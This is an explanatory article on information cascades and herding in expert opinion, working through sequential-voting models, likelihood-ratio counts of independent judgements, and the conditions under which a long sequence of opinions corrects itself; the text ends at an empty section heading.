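# How to recognise and prevent information cascades in expert opinion

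## What an information cascade is

An information cascade can arise when people choose one after another and each can see the earlier choices. Once those choices amount to stronger evidence than any single person holds, the next person does best to follow them, whatever her own evidence suggests. The person after her follows for the same reason, and the majority grows without anyone adding to the evidence behind it. Economists developed the theory around 1990 to explain fads and the quick success or failure of share offerings. It also bears on how much evidence a large expert majority provides.

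Suppose a hospital asks a panel of doctors, one at a time, whether a new treatment works. Each has studied patient records that the others have not seen, and leans towards yes or no. The leanings are equally reliable and right more often than wrong, and before anyone speaks the two answers are equally likely. The first doctor has only her own records to go by, and she says yes because they favour the treatment. The second doctor hears her answer, and if his records also favour the treatment, he says yes. If they do not, his evidence and hers cancel out, and he may as well toss a coin. In this example, he also says yes.

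The third doctor's records point to no. She can tell from the first doctor's yes that the first set of records pointed to yes, which cancels out her own evidence. The second doctor may have said yes on a coin toss, but the second set of records is still more likely to have favoured the treatment than not. The third doctor therefore has good reason to say yes despite her own evidence.

The third doctor would also have said yes if her records had favoured the treatment, so the fourth doctor learns nothing from her answer. He hears three yeses that rest on at most two sets of records, which puts him in the same position she was in, and the fiftieth doctor will be in it too. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) works through this example with anonymous "individuals" in place of doctors.

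### Signals, beliefs and herds

A doctor's private signal is the evidence that she has and the others cannot see directly. The signal's accuracy, p, is the probability that it points to the true answer. The public belief is the probability that an observer would give to the claim from the visible choices alone. To combine the two, the observer uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable some evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A yes signal that is right 70 percent of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3. A no signal of the same accuracy has the inverse ratio, so one yes signal and one no signal cancel.

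A rational doctor multiplies the odds implied by the earlier doctors' visible choices by the likelihood ratio of her own signal, and says yes if the result is above one. If signals are 70 percent accurate, yeses from the first two doctors imply odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of yes. If the third doctor's own signal points to no, the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1, so she still says yes. An information cascade has begun when a doctor would make the same choice whatever signal she received.

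A doctor is in a cascade if she would have voted the same way with different evidence, whether or not she privately agrees with the vote. If two doctors would both have voted for a treatment whatever their own records showed, the one whose records favour it is in the cascade as fully as the one whose records do not. A list of votes cannot show whose records favoured the treatment.

In a herd, everyone from some point on makes the same choice. In the basic model, a cascade produces a herd. The first person in the cascade does not change the public belief, so the next person, who has the same kind of signal, faces the same belief and makes the same choice. This continues until outside news arrives. A cascade may not produce a herd if the crowd itself changes the payoff. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) describe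 a long string of adopters who make adoption less rewarding, so that the next person does the opposite whatever her signal. An overcrowded research topic might work like this. Opinions about matters of fact mostly do not, because a claim does not become less true when more people believe it.

A herd can form without a cascade. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that cascades may never arise even in settings where herds must form. Suppose the doctors' records vary in strength and occasionally contain overwhelming evidence. After twenty yeses, the next doctor will say no only if her records strongly support it. If she says yes, the others learn that they did not, which is weak evidence for yes. As the run lengthens, the evidence needed to dissent grows stronger, and eventually dissent stops, although every doctor still consults her own records.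 The absence of dissenters is therefore weak evidence in this kind of herd, but it is no evidence in a cascade, where nobody would have dissented whatever their records showed.

### The three papers of 1992

The theory came out in three papers in the same year, each about a different puzzle. Welch (1992), in *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades*, studied companies selling shares to the public for the first time. When investors decide in sequence, the later ones learn from what the earlier ones bought, and it can soon become optimal for them to ignore their own information. Offerings should then succeed or fail quickly. Welch also found that an issuer may set the price low just to rule out failure, and that an underwriter may prefer a scattered market in which investors communicate less. Whoever controls the sequence may therefore have an interest in how much the participants learn from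 one another.

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) asks why people do what everyone else is doing even when their own information suggests something quite different. His examples include people choosing restaurants or deciding how many children to have, voters who follow the polls, and academics who work on whatever topic is "hot".

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch started from two features of social conformity. It is local, so pupils at one school may take drugs while those at another refuse them, and it is fragile, so a small shock can reverse settled behaviour. Existing explanations were punishment of deviants, gains from doing what others do, a taste for conformity, and communication. They argued that none of these explained the fragility. A cascade does, because the group stops gathering evidence so early that it stays close to the borderline between the two choices.

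The three papers have partly overlapping origins, because the one on fads absorbed parts of a draft that Welch had written in 1989. Banerjee worked independently and used the term "herding". According to the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, he meant essentially the same thing as "information cascade", but economists have since used "herding" for several other things, so the survey keeps to "cascade". This loose usage can mislead readers of the older literature. Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, count bank runs and managers who guard their reputations as rational herding, alongside cascades. An author who reports herding among experts may therefore have found that information was lost, or only that the experts agree.

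### What a cascade needs

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch compared their model with real cases, looking for ones in which people decide in sequence, combine their own information with what they see of others, and see others' actions rather than hear their arguments. They also preferred cases without penalties for dissent, since penalties can produce agreement without a cascade. Banerjee's analysis and the later survey show two further requirements, which concern how much a choice can express and what people gain by choosing.

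The sequence need not be strict, as long as some people give their opinions after others. A chair who goes round the table deliberately creates a sequence. An open letter has one if signatures are added over several weeks, and a scientific literature has one in its publication dates. Experts who all fill in a questionnaire before anyone sees the results do not meet this condition, however closely they agree.

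Later people must be able to see earlier choices, but they need little detail. In the basic model, they need to know only the number of yeses minus the number of noes. Cascades can also form when people remember only the last few choices. The number of signatories on a letter is therefore enough, as is a single figure for the share of experts who hold a view.

A cascade requires that later people do not see, or do not use, the evidence behind earlier choices. If every doctor on the panel read her predecessors' records, the evidence would accumulate, and a long enough run of contrary records would change the panel's opinion. Experts often lack that access. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper she is reviewing. She cannot judge its quality perfectly, so the earlier rejection should tilt her towards rejecting it,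 and a third referee who knows of two rejections has even more reason to do so. Publishing the reasons for a conclusion does not remove the problem unless people read them. A researcher who cites a paper's conclusion without ever looking at its data treats the paper as just a vote. Some of this is unavoidable, since even among physicists, few can examine the evidence for every major theory.

A cascade also requires choices that are coarser than the beliefs behind them. For example, a doctor who is 55 percent sure and one who is 95 percent sure both say yes. Banerjee gives a contrasting case in which people take turns estimating an unknown average. Each person has one noisy measurement, sees all the earlier estimates and announces her best guess. Because any change in her measurement would have changed her guess, later people can work out what she measured, and the guesses converge on the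 truth. A forecast stated as a probability comes close to this, but a signature on a prepared statement reveals very little about how sure the signer is.

Giving people a few more answers to choose from may not prevent a cascade. In an example from the 2021 survey, signals are 70 percent accurate, the truth is either 0 or 1, and the penalty for an answer is the square of its distance from the truth. If people can answer only 0 or 1, the first person's answer reveals her signal. If they can also answer one-half, she picks it whatever her signal is, because the average penalty is 0.25, compared with 0.3 for following her signal. Everyone after her does the same. Five options do much better than three, but when signals are only 51 percent accurate, people stay at or near the middle even with forty-nine options. By this reasoning, a panel that allows the answer "uncertain" may learn less than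 one that requires a yes or no.

Finally, nobody gains by informing those who come after. A panel member does well if her own vote turns out right, and a forecaster if her own forecast does. Science is a partial exception, because it rewards whoever is first. Banerjee found that a larger prize for being first weakens herding, but only if it is much larger than the reward for following. People with evidence of their own may then hold out until the crowd behind one answer passes a certain size. If the prize is only somewhat larger, they join the crowd as early as before.

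Tonsillectomy is the expert case that Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch develop furthest. For decades surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children, largely as a routine, and the practice spread without support from any controlled study. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate and others three times that rate, and investigators could find no explanation for the gap except local medical opinion. This evidence is consistent with doctors watching what their colleagues do, but also with differences in training or fees. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch offer the case as an illustration and warn that other forces may be at work alongside a cascade.

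### Why rational people make a badly informed group

Nobody on the hospital panel makes a mistake. Given what she knows, the third doctor is more likely to be right if she follows the others than if she dissents. But her choice harms the people who decide after her, and Banerjee gives an example of how large the harm can be.

A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Common knowledge slightly favours A, at 51 percent to 49. Each person also has a private signal, all of the same quality, and 99 of the 100 signals favour B. The one person whose signal favours A happens to go first, and she chooses A. The second person infers her signal from her choice. His own signal favours B and cancels hers, so he falls back on the common knowledge and chooses A. He would have chosen A with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and is in the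 same position he was. The same reasoning applies to everyone after them, and all hundred people choose A, although their signals taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

If the second person had followed his own signal, the third would have seen one choice for each restaurant, added her own signal for B and gone there, and so would everyone after her. His choice did not make him worse off in expectation, but it left the other 98 much worse off. In economics, an externality is an effect on other people that the person causing it has no reason to consider, and Banerjee named this one the "herd externality". Anyone who follows the visible majority withholds their own evidence from everyone who chooses later. A person who overrates her own judgement can therefore help the group, because her choices continue to reveal what she knows.

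Cascades arise when people choose in sequence and can see earlier choices, so one way to prevent them is to limit what people see. Banerjee found that if the members of a large enough group did not yet know their places in the order, they might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch similarly suggest that a patient seeking a second opinion may do well not to tell the second doctor what the first one said.

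### Two jobs and the order of the steps

Someone judging an existing majority cannot change how it formed, but she can start by counting how many of its members were still using their own evidence when they chose. She needs to adjust that count because people do not weigh others' choices quite as the model assumes. She can then ask whether the sequence could correct itself if it began badly, and how little new public evidence would reverse it. The agreement may also not be a cascade at all, since a public event that moved everyone at once, or a concern for reputation, can look the same from outside. For a scientific claim, she can then trace the citations back to the first evidence, and for a public scare, she can trace back through the repetition that made the risk familiar.

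Someone who has yet to collect opinions is better placed than someone weighing opinions already given, because she decides who sees what and when. She first chooses between a speaking order and a simultaneous vote, then decides on anonymity and the number of rounds. The debate among AI researchers over the dangers of their field, in which alarm and dismissal have both come in waves, calls for both kinds of work. Readers need to weigh the public statements as they stand, and can compare them with the answers researchers gave separately in surveys.

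## Counting the independent judgements behind a run of agreement

Fifty doctors on the hospital panel said yes, but their answers rested on at most two sets of records. The binary model that Bikhchandani and colleagues set out in 1992 can be used to calculate how much evidence such a run of agreement contains.

As before, yes and no are equally likely at the start, every signal has the same accuracy p, and a doctor who finds both answers equally probable tosses a coin. The signals are independent given the truth about the treatment, so an error in one doctor's signal makes an error in another's no more likely. In the examples below, p is 0.6 unless stated otherwise.

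### The first two speakers

Suppose the treatment works. The first doctor says yes if her signal is right, which has probability p. The second doctor also says yes if his signal is right. If his signal is wrong, it cancels hers, so he tosses the coin and says yes half the time. The chance that both say yes is therefore p × [p + (1 − p)/2], or p(1 + p)/2.

Both doctors can say no only if the first doctor's signal is wrong, which has probability 1 − p. The second doctor then says no if his signal is also wrong, or if it is right but the coin lands on no. The probability of two noes is therefore (1 − p) × [(1 − p) + p/2], or (1 − p)(2 − p)/2. The doctors give different answers only if their signals differ and the coin matches the second doctor's signal. This can happen in two orders, yes then no or no then yes, each with probability p(1 − p)/2.

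| First two answers, if the treatment works | Probability | At p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes (correct cascade) | p(1 + p)/2 | 0.48 |
| No, no (wrong cascade) | (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 | 0.28 |
| One of each (no cascade) | p(1 − p) | 0.24 |

After two yeses, a third doctor whose own signal points to no should give the treatment a probability of (p + 1)/3. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, Ohio State University's lecture notes on the 1992 paper, derives this figure. At p = 0.6 it is 53 percent, just over half, so she should say yes. Likewise, after two noes, a third doctor whose signal points to yes should say no.

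If the first two doctors disagree, everyone can work out that their signals pointed opposite ways. The signals cancel, so the third and fourth doctors are in the same positions as the first and second were. The lecture notes compare this to deuce in tennis, where play goes on until one side is two points ahead. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) describes the process as a random walk that stops when either side leads by two.

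Every pair that starts level faces the same three probabilities, and a pair that ends level only postpones the result. The eventual chance of a correct cascade is therefore the chance of two correct answers divided by the chance that the two answers match:

p(1 + p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

At p = 0.6 this is 0.48 divided by 0.76, or about 63 percent. The other 37 percent of the time, the panel settles permanently on the wrong answer.

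On average, fewer than three doctors speak before the cascade begins. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten speakers is 0.24 to the fifth power, which is less than one in a thousand. Even if the signals were almost worthless, it would still be just under one in a thousand, because p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter.

### What twenty yeses are worth

In a run of twenty yeses, the first two have a probability of 0.48 if the treatment works and 0.28 if it does not, a likelihood ratio of about 1.71. Most of this comes from the first doctor, whose yes has a ratio of 1.5. The second doctor's yes multiplies this by only 1.14, because he may have tossed a coin. The other eighteen doctors would have said yes in either case, so their answers do not change the ratio.

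If all twenty doctors had written down yes without hearing the others' answers, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5 to the twentieth power, or about 3,325. Starting from even odds, the observer would then be more than 99.9 percent sure that the treatment works. The spoken run should make her 63 percent sure, and another thirty spoken yeses would not change her estimate.

Larger panels have the same problem. If each signal is right 60 percent of the time (p = 0.6), a majority of 101 independent signals is right about 98 percent of the time, but a cascade of 101 doctors is right about 63 percent, only three points better than one doctor alone. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues measure this improvement as a share of the gap between a single signal's accuracy and certainty. The share is about 8 percent at p = 0.6. It is close to zero for very weak signals and approaches one half for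 very strong ones.

### If an undecided doctor follows her own signal

The coin toss is a convention, and many later papers drop it. In *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025), for example, a person who finds the two answers equally probable follows her own signal, as she might if she trusted her own judgement very slightly more than other people's. The second doctor's answer then always reveals his signal, so two yeses mean two favourable sets of records, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 squared, or 2.25.

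The probabilities for each pair also become simpler. In *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment* (2015), a correct cascade begins with probability p² and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)². Otherwise, the pair stays level. The eventual chance of a correct cascade is p²/[p² + (1 − p)²], or about 69 percent at p = 0.6. The panel does better because it takes longer to settle. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten speakers is still 2.5 percent, and on average almost four doctors speak before a cascade begins.

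The accuracy of the signals matters more than the rule for ties. The table gives the value of any unanimous run of two or more speakers, and the eventual chance that a cascade is correct.

| Signal accuracy | Cascade correct (coin toss) | Likelihood ratio (coin toss) | Cascade correct (own signal) | Likelihood ratio (own signal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 57% | 1.3 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 63% | 1.7 | 69% | 2.25 |
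| 0.7 | 75% | 3.1 | 84% | 5.4 |
| 0.8 | 86% | 6 | 94% | 16 |
| 0.9 | 94% | 15.5 | 99% | 81 |

A majority that rests on two judgements may therefore be good evidence if both judgements were good. An observer who finds a cascade learns that the size of the majority is weak evidence, but the majority may still be right.

### When some speakers know more

Suppose the first doctor's signal has an accuracy of 0.8 and everyone else's has an accuracy of 0.6. If she says yes, her answer has a likelihood ratio of 4. Even if the second doctor's records point to no, the odds are still about 2.7 to 1 in favour of yes, so he says yes whatever his records show. The cascade begins with him, and the whole run of agreement reflects only the first doctor's signal.

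This panel is right 80 percent of the time, so it does better than a panel of equals. But a first speaker who is only slightly more accurate than the others does harm. If her accuracy is 0.61, the second doctor no longer faces a tie and always follows her, and the panel is right 61 percent of the time. If it is 0.59, he trusts his own records, so the third doctor learns from two people, and the panel eventually settles on the right answer about 66 percent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that, in general, everyone after the second speaker is better off if the first is slightly less accurate than the others rather than slightly more accurate. They also warned that a completely decisive first speaker is often unrealistic. With more varied signals, she would have a disproportionate influence but wouldn't settle the matter alone.

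When people can choose when to act, the best informed have the least to gain from waiting to hear others' views. The later version of the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a model in which people know the accuracy of their own signals but not of anyone else's. Everyone waits until the person with the most accurate signal acts, then everyone else immediately does the same. A long silence followed by a rush of agreement may therefore reflect only one person's judgement.

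A well-informed person who speaks late can end a cascade. Suppose that twenty doctors with an accuracy of 0.6 have said yes, and the next has an accuracy of 0.8. The twenty answers together have a likelihood ratio of 1.71, while her own records have a ratio of 4, so she follows her records. If she says no, and the others know how accurate she is, the odds become about 2.3 to 1 against the treatment, and every later doctor with an accuracy of 0.6 will also say no. If she says yes, her answer adds more evidence than the previous twenty combined.

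### When the evidence itself is visible

The calculation changes if the doctors can see one another's records as well as hear the answers. Suppose the first two sets of records favour the treatment and the next five do not. If the doctors only hear the answers, the first two say yes and the other five follow them. An observer hears seven yeses, which have a likelihood ratio of 1.71 in favour of the treatment.

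On a panel with open records, the third doctor sees two favourable sets and one unfavourable, and says yes. The fourth sees two of each and tosses a coin. The fifth sees three unfavourable sets and two favourable, and says no, as do the sixth and seventh. By the end, everyone can see five unfavourable sets out of seven, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.4 against the treatment. The two panels had the same evidence and behaved identically until the cascade began.

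When speakers can see only earlier answers, the order in which the records come up can decide the outcome. If two favourable sets of records come first and two unfavourable sets follow, everyone says yes, whereas the reverse order makes everyone say no. When the records are open, later speakers see the same evidence from the first four in either order. Someone judging a panel with open records should therefore count the records and give the votes no further weight.

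Experts who have discussed the evidence with one or two colleagues may still be in a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that seeing one earlier person's signal is much like having a more accurate signal of one's own, which makes wrong cascades rarer but does not eliminate them.

### How to count

Suppose twelve experts have answered a yes-or-no question, ten saying yes and two saying no. If their judgements were independent and each had an accuracy of 0.6, the two noes would cancel two of the yeses, leaving eight. The likelihood ratio in favour of yes would be 1.5 (0.6/0.4) to the eighth power, or about 26.

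An observer who suspects a cascade should first order the statements by the date on which each expert made up her mind, because that date determines which earlier statements she could have taken into account. A paper published in June may report a conclusion its author reached in January. Suppose the order is no, yes, yes, no, and then eight yeses.

The observer next takes the statements in pairs from the beginning and cancels each pair that disagrees. Here the first expert cancels the second, and the third cancels the fourth. The fifth and sixth both say yes. This gives yes a lead of two, so private signals no longer affect the answers from the seventh expert onwards, and the observer counts only the first six statements. After the cancellations, the majority of ten to two provides only as much evidence as two yeses alone, a likelihood ratio of 1.71, or 2.25 if undecided experts follow their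 own signals.

If the experts differ in accuracy, the observer can track a running likelihood ratio instead of a lead. She multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each new statement until the public evidence is too strong for the next speaker's signal to overturn. *Observational Learning with a Budget* states the condition for a yes cascade as a threshold that the public likelihood ratio has to cross. Once the ratio crosses a speaker's threshold, that speaker's statement adds no evidence. The observer has to check the threshold again for each speaker, because one with a stronger signal may still be using that signal.

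She should also look for late speakers who had not seen the earlier statements. Suppose that four of the last eighteen doctors in the run of twenty had written down a yes before hearing anyone else. Each of those answers counts as a full signal wherever it falls in the sequence, and together they raise the likelihood ratio from 1.71 to about 8.7. A few answers given in isolation can therefore be stronger evidence than many more from people who had heard the others agree.

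Late dissent is informative too. In the model with equal accuracies, nobody dissents once one side leads by two. If some experts in a real sequence dissent long after that point, they may have had better evidence or not known what the others thought, or the experts may have deferred to one another less than the model assumes. In any of these cases, a count that stops at the first lead of two leaves out independent judgements.

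### Where the count misleads

The count is based on even odds before anyone speaks. Suppose instead that evidence known to everyone already favoured the treatment by 2 to 1. Even if the first doctor's own records pointed against it, the odds would still be about 1.3 to 1 in favour, so she would say yes whatever her records showed. The run would then contain no private judgements, and the observer should count the shared evidence once and ignore the answers.

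It also assumes that the signals are independent. If the first two doctors had read the same records, their two yeses would count as at most one signal. The same is true of experts who analyse a single dataset with the same methods, even if none of them knows what the others concluded.

In the model, people receive their signals without effort, but real evidence takes time to study. If a second doctor is only as accurate as the first, he gains nothing by reading his own records after hearing her answer, because at most they would offset it and leave him with a tie. If reading them takes any effort, he does better to copy her answer, and so does everyone after him. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this case to show how a small effort can reduce a whole run of agreement to one signal. Before counting the second speaker's judgement as independent, an observer should therefore find out whether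 he examined the evidence.

The accuracy of expert judgement is usually unknown, so it is safer to calculate with a range of values. For accuracies between 0.55 and 0.8, the likelihood ratio of a unanimous run varies from 1.3 to 16, depending also on the rule for ties. The experts' beliefs about one another's accuracy also matter, because they determine where the cascade begins. If the experts thought the first speaker's accuracy was 0.8 when it was really 0.6, they would all have followed her, and the run's likelihood ratio would be only 1.5, the value given by her true accuracy.

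If signals vary in strength, two matching answers may not start a cascade. Even so, under suitable conditions, the public evidence in the model is weaker than two of the strongest possible signals combined.

The same totals can support opposite conclusions, depending on the order in which the experts spoke. Suppose nineteen experts say yes and one says no. If the no came first, it cancels the yes that followed, and the remaining eighteen yeses together have the usual likelihood ratio of 1.71. If the no came last, from someone with an accuracy of 0.8 who had heard nineteen less accurate people say yes, the evidence favours no by about 2.3 to 1. Callander and Hörner (2009) showed in *The wisdom of the minority* that people who see only the totals may do best to follow the minority when some people are much better informed than others and the well informed are not too numerous. The minority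 may then consist of late speakers who had strong reasons to disagree with the majority.

Totals are even less useful if they leave out one side. An open letter shows who signed it, but not who read it and declined. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model in which people see only how many others have said yes, without knowing the order of decisions or their own place in it. In a large population, a yes cascade is then almost certain to begin, whether or not yes is the right answer. If a long list of names would have appeared either way, its likelihood ratio is close to one. People who know roughly how late they are deciding can infer more, because a short list at a late stage suggests that many have declined.

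Finally, the count assumes that each person saw everyone who came before. Suppose three experts estimate a quantity, and the second and third have each seen only the first one's estimate. The first measures 10 and announces 10. The second measures 14, averages it with the first estimate and announces 12. The third measures 18, does the same and announces 14. Averaging the three announcements gives 12 rather than 14, the average of the measurements, because all three announcements include the first measurement. The total of the measurements is twice the second announcement plus twice the third, minus the first.

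The subtraction is an example of what *Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful* calls "anti-imitation". The paper shows that in most natural arrangements other than single file, a fully rational person must give negative weight to some of the people she observes and, on balance, imitate no more than one person. An observer who does not know who saw whom cannot make this correction, so she should not treat each new opinion as an independent judgement.

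## Judging whether a long sequence of opinions will correct itself

In the binary model, once one side leads by two, nobody's answer depends on their own records, so a panel that starts badly never recovers. Other sequences do recover, and economists say that asymptotic learning occurs if the probability of a correct choice approaches one as the sequence grows. This depends mainly on how strong one person's evidence can be.

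### The strongest possible signal

A doctor's private belief is the probability she would give to "yes" if she started from even odds and saw only her own records. Private beliefs are bounded if they always stay within some fixed limits, such as 0.3 and 0.7. They are unbounded if a doctor's private belief will occasionally fall outside the limits, however close to 0 and 1 those limits are set.

Smith and Sørensen (2000) studied the case where there are two possible answers and everyone wants to answer correctly. They showed that opinions eventually settle on the right answer if private beliefs are unbounded, but may settle permanently on the wrong one if private beliefs are bounded.

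Suppose private beliefs lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The least favourable records a doctor can have then give a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If the public belief is above 0.7, the odds in favour of yes are above 2.33, and multiplying them by 0.43 still leaves them above one. Every doctor therefore says yes, and the public belief does not change.

The public belief cannot be far above 0.7. The last informative answer came when the odds were at most 2.33, and it multiplied them by at most another 2.33. The odds therefore never exceed about 5.4, a public belief of 84 percent. A rational observer who is 84 percent sure is wrong 16 percent of the time, so the panel ends up wrong between 16 and 30 percent of the time, however many doctors speak.

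With unbounded beliefs, the public belief cannot get stuck in this way. Suppose it has settled at 95 percent in favour of a treatment that does not work. The next doctor's records always have some chance of being strong enough to make her say no, and this chance is higher if the treatment fails than if it works. The chance stays roughly constant while the public belief stays near 95 percent, so an observer who counted the noes among many thousands of doctors could tell whether the treatment works. The public belief would then move, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this argument to show that the public belief can settle only at certainty, and rational observers do not become certain of something false.

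Some evidence is strong in only one direction. For example, a few patient records might prove that a drug is dangerous, while no set of records could come close to proving that it is safe. Experts who wrongly agreed that the drug was safe would then eventually correct themselves, but they might never correct a mistaken consensus that it was dangerous.

### Why one dissent can undo a long herd

Suppose a doctor says "no" after fifty others have said "yes". She heard their answers, weighed them together with her own records, and still thought "no" was more likely. An observer with no records of his own should agree with her, since she knows everything he knows and more. Her answer therefore brings the public belief in "yes" below one half, however long the run was. Economists call this the overturning principle.

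A herd can form without a cascade even if private beliefs are bounded. Suppose they are spread evenly between 30 and 70 percent. The first yes raises the public belief to 60 percent, and the next four raise it to 64.7, 67.1, 68.4 and 69.1 percent. Further yeses bring it closer to 70 percent, but it never reaches that level, so no cascade begins. After ten yeses, the chance that the next doctor says no is about one in 500 if the treatment fails and one in 1,100 if it works. A no would lower the public belief from 69.9 percent to just under 50 percent.

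The public belief is that of a rational observer, so it always settles as information accumulates. If it settles at a level that favours yes, the noes must eventually stop, because endless noes would keep pulling it back below one half. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this a "limit cascade". In this example, the panel settles on the wrong answer 30 percent of the time, and a list of its answers would look the same as a list from a true cascade.

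The overturning principle assumes that the dissenter is rational and shares everyone else's aims. According to lecture notes on the paper by Smith and Sørensen, a contrary choice in a herd may come from a strong signal or from someone irrational. Suppose one doctor in a hundred says no by mistake, whatever her records show. After ten yeses, a no is much more likely to be a mistake than a sign of strong evidence, so it lowers the public belief only from 69.9 percent to about 68 percent. An observer should therefore find out why a late dissenter disagrees before giving her answer much weight.

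### Why unbounded beliefs may not be enough

Normally distributed signals are unbounded. Suppose each doctor estimates the treatment's effect with a normally distributed error. The estimates centre on a positive value if the treatment works and on an equally large negative value if it does not, and they have the right sign 60 percent of the time. An estimate can in principle fall any distance from the centre, so a sufficiently extreme one could overturn any public belief short of certainty.

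But such an estimate may be extremely rare. If the treatment does not work and the public belief in it is 70 percent, the next doctor says no about 8 percent of the time. At a public belief of 90 percent, this falls to about once in 45,000 times, and no real panel has enough members to expect even one such dissent. If the estimates had the right sign 80 percent of the time, about a third of doctors would dissent from the same mistaken belief of 90 percent.

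Bikhchandani and colleagues note that no data can distinguish signals that are overwhelming only extremely rarely from signals that never are. An observer of a real field therefore cannot establish that its evidence is unbounded, but she can ask how often anyone has found evidence strong enough to make them defy the majority.

### How fast the evidence grows

The speed of learning is easiest to measure in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. If the doctors could read one another's records, the log-odds would grow in proportion to the number of doctors. Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz, in *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* (2017), proved that growth is always slower than this when only the answers are visible. Once the panel has settled on the right answer, each further yes raises the log-odds by about the chance that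 the doctor would have said no if the panel had been wrong. That chance shrinks as the public belief strengthens, so the gain from each new doctor falls towards zero.

How slowly the log-odds grow depends on how often strong signals occur. *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* also gives an example of signals for which they grow almost in proportion to the number of speakers. With normal signals, they grow only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of that number. Going from a thousand speakers to a million would then raise the log-odds by roughly 40 percent, whereas with open records they would become a thousand times larger.

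Rosenberg and Vieille (2019) proposed a test of speed based on the number of mistakes. They call learning efficient if the expected total number of wrong choices is finite. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, give their condition for signals that are equally strong in both directions:

∫₀¹ 1/F(x) dx < ∞

Here F(x) is the probability that a private belief is below x. If the public belief in a false claim is 1 − x, only someone with a private belief below x will dissent, so 1/F(x) is roughly the wait for a dissenter. The condition is that these waits do not grow too quickly as x approaches zero.

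Private beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1 fail this test, even though one person in fifty has a private belief below 1 percent or above 99 percent. The wrong choices eventually stop, but wrong herds occasionally last so long that the expected number of wrong choices is infinite. Normally distributed signals do even worse, because very strong signals are much rarer.

Brandl and colleagues asked whether a planner could speed up learning by controlling what each person sees of earlier choices. A person who sees a precise summary of those choices chooses more accurately, but she relies on the summary, so her choice reveals little about her own evidence. A vaguer summary makes her choice more revealing but less accurate. For a broad class of unbounded signals that excludes normal ones, they proved that no disclosure policy can make learning efficient if it is inefficient when everyone sees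 all earlier choices.

Hiding some choices can still reduce the number of mistakes. In one of their examples, nearly all signals are right two-thirds of the time, and a very few reveal the truth. If everyone sees every earlier choice, the first person's choice starts a herd, which is wrong about a third of the time. If the second person does not see the first person's choice, the chance of a wrong herd falls to about 7 in 27, or 26 percent.

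Paying people to dissent can make learning efficient, but the planner must be ready to offer nearly the full value of a correct answer an unlimited number of times. She would rarely have to pay, because few people dissent from a strong consensus even with the subsidy. Brandl and colleagues prove that her expected spending can be made as small as she likes. A funder who promised to reward such dissent might therefore spend very little, but would need enough money to make the promise credible.

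### Who sees whose opinion

Acemoglu, Dahleh, Lobel and Ozdaglar studied sequences in which each person sees only some of the earlier choices (*Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, 2011). With unbounded beliefs, learning succeeds as long as later people do not keep relying on the same small group of early speakers. With bounded beliefs, learning usually fails, but it can succeed in some networks where a few people keep choosing without seeing many of the earlier choices.

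Seeing other people's choices can improve a person's own choice while making it less useful to others. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (Noguchi, Sato and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three people whose signals are each 90 percent accurate. If the second person does not see the first one's choice, the third can infer both their signals and follow the majority of the three, and she is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If the second person does see the first choice, and people choose no whenever the evidence is balanced, the third is wrong 6.4 percent of the time. This is because the second person says no after a first no whatever his own signal is, so the third cannot infer that signal.

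This example favours isolation because all the signals are equally strong. If some people have much stronger evidence than others, it can be better for everyone to see all the earlier opinions. A no after a long run of yeses then shows that the speaker had strong evidence, and a later return to yes shows that someone had even stronger evidence for yes. If the first dissenter had not seen the run, her no would not show how strong her evidence was.

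Noguchi and colleagues compared panels in which members of an initial group each choose in isolation and everyone after them sees all the earlier choices. As conclusive signals become more common, the best size for the initial group falls, eventually to zero. It falls sooner if ordinary signals are less accurate. Isolation is therefore most valuable in fields where each expert has moderately good evidence and hardly anyone has a decisive result.

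### Answers with more detail

People giving opinions in sequence can learn even from weak signals if they report how sure they are. At a public belief of 70 percent, a doctor whose signal is right 60 percent of the time would say yes whatever the signal was, but she would report 78 percent after a favourable signal and 61 percent after an unfavourable one.

If people must choose from a list of separate answers, a wrong cascade can always arise. But there is no cascade if any change in their evidence changes their best answer, as when Banerjee's group estimated an average. Bikhchandani and colleagues trace this general result to a 1993 paper by Lee.

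Opinions on a continuous scale may still fail to correct themselves, depending on how people are rewarded. In one version of Banerjee's model, people can choose any number between 0 and 1 but gain only if they choose the true value exactly. Copying an earlier choice gives them a real chance of being right, while choosing a slightly different number gives them almost none, so they can settle on a wrong number. Forecasters may behave similarly if they round their probabilities to the nearest ten percent, or if only the forecaster closest to the consensus gets credit.

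### More than two answers, and different aims

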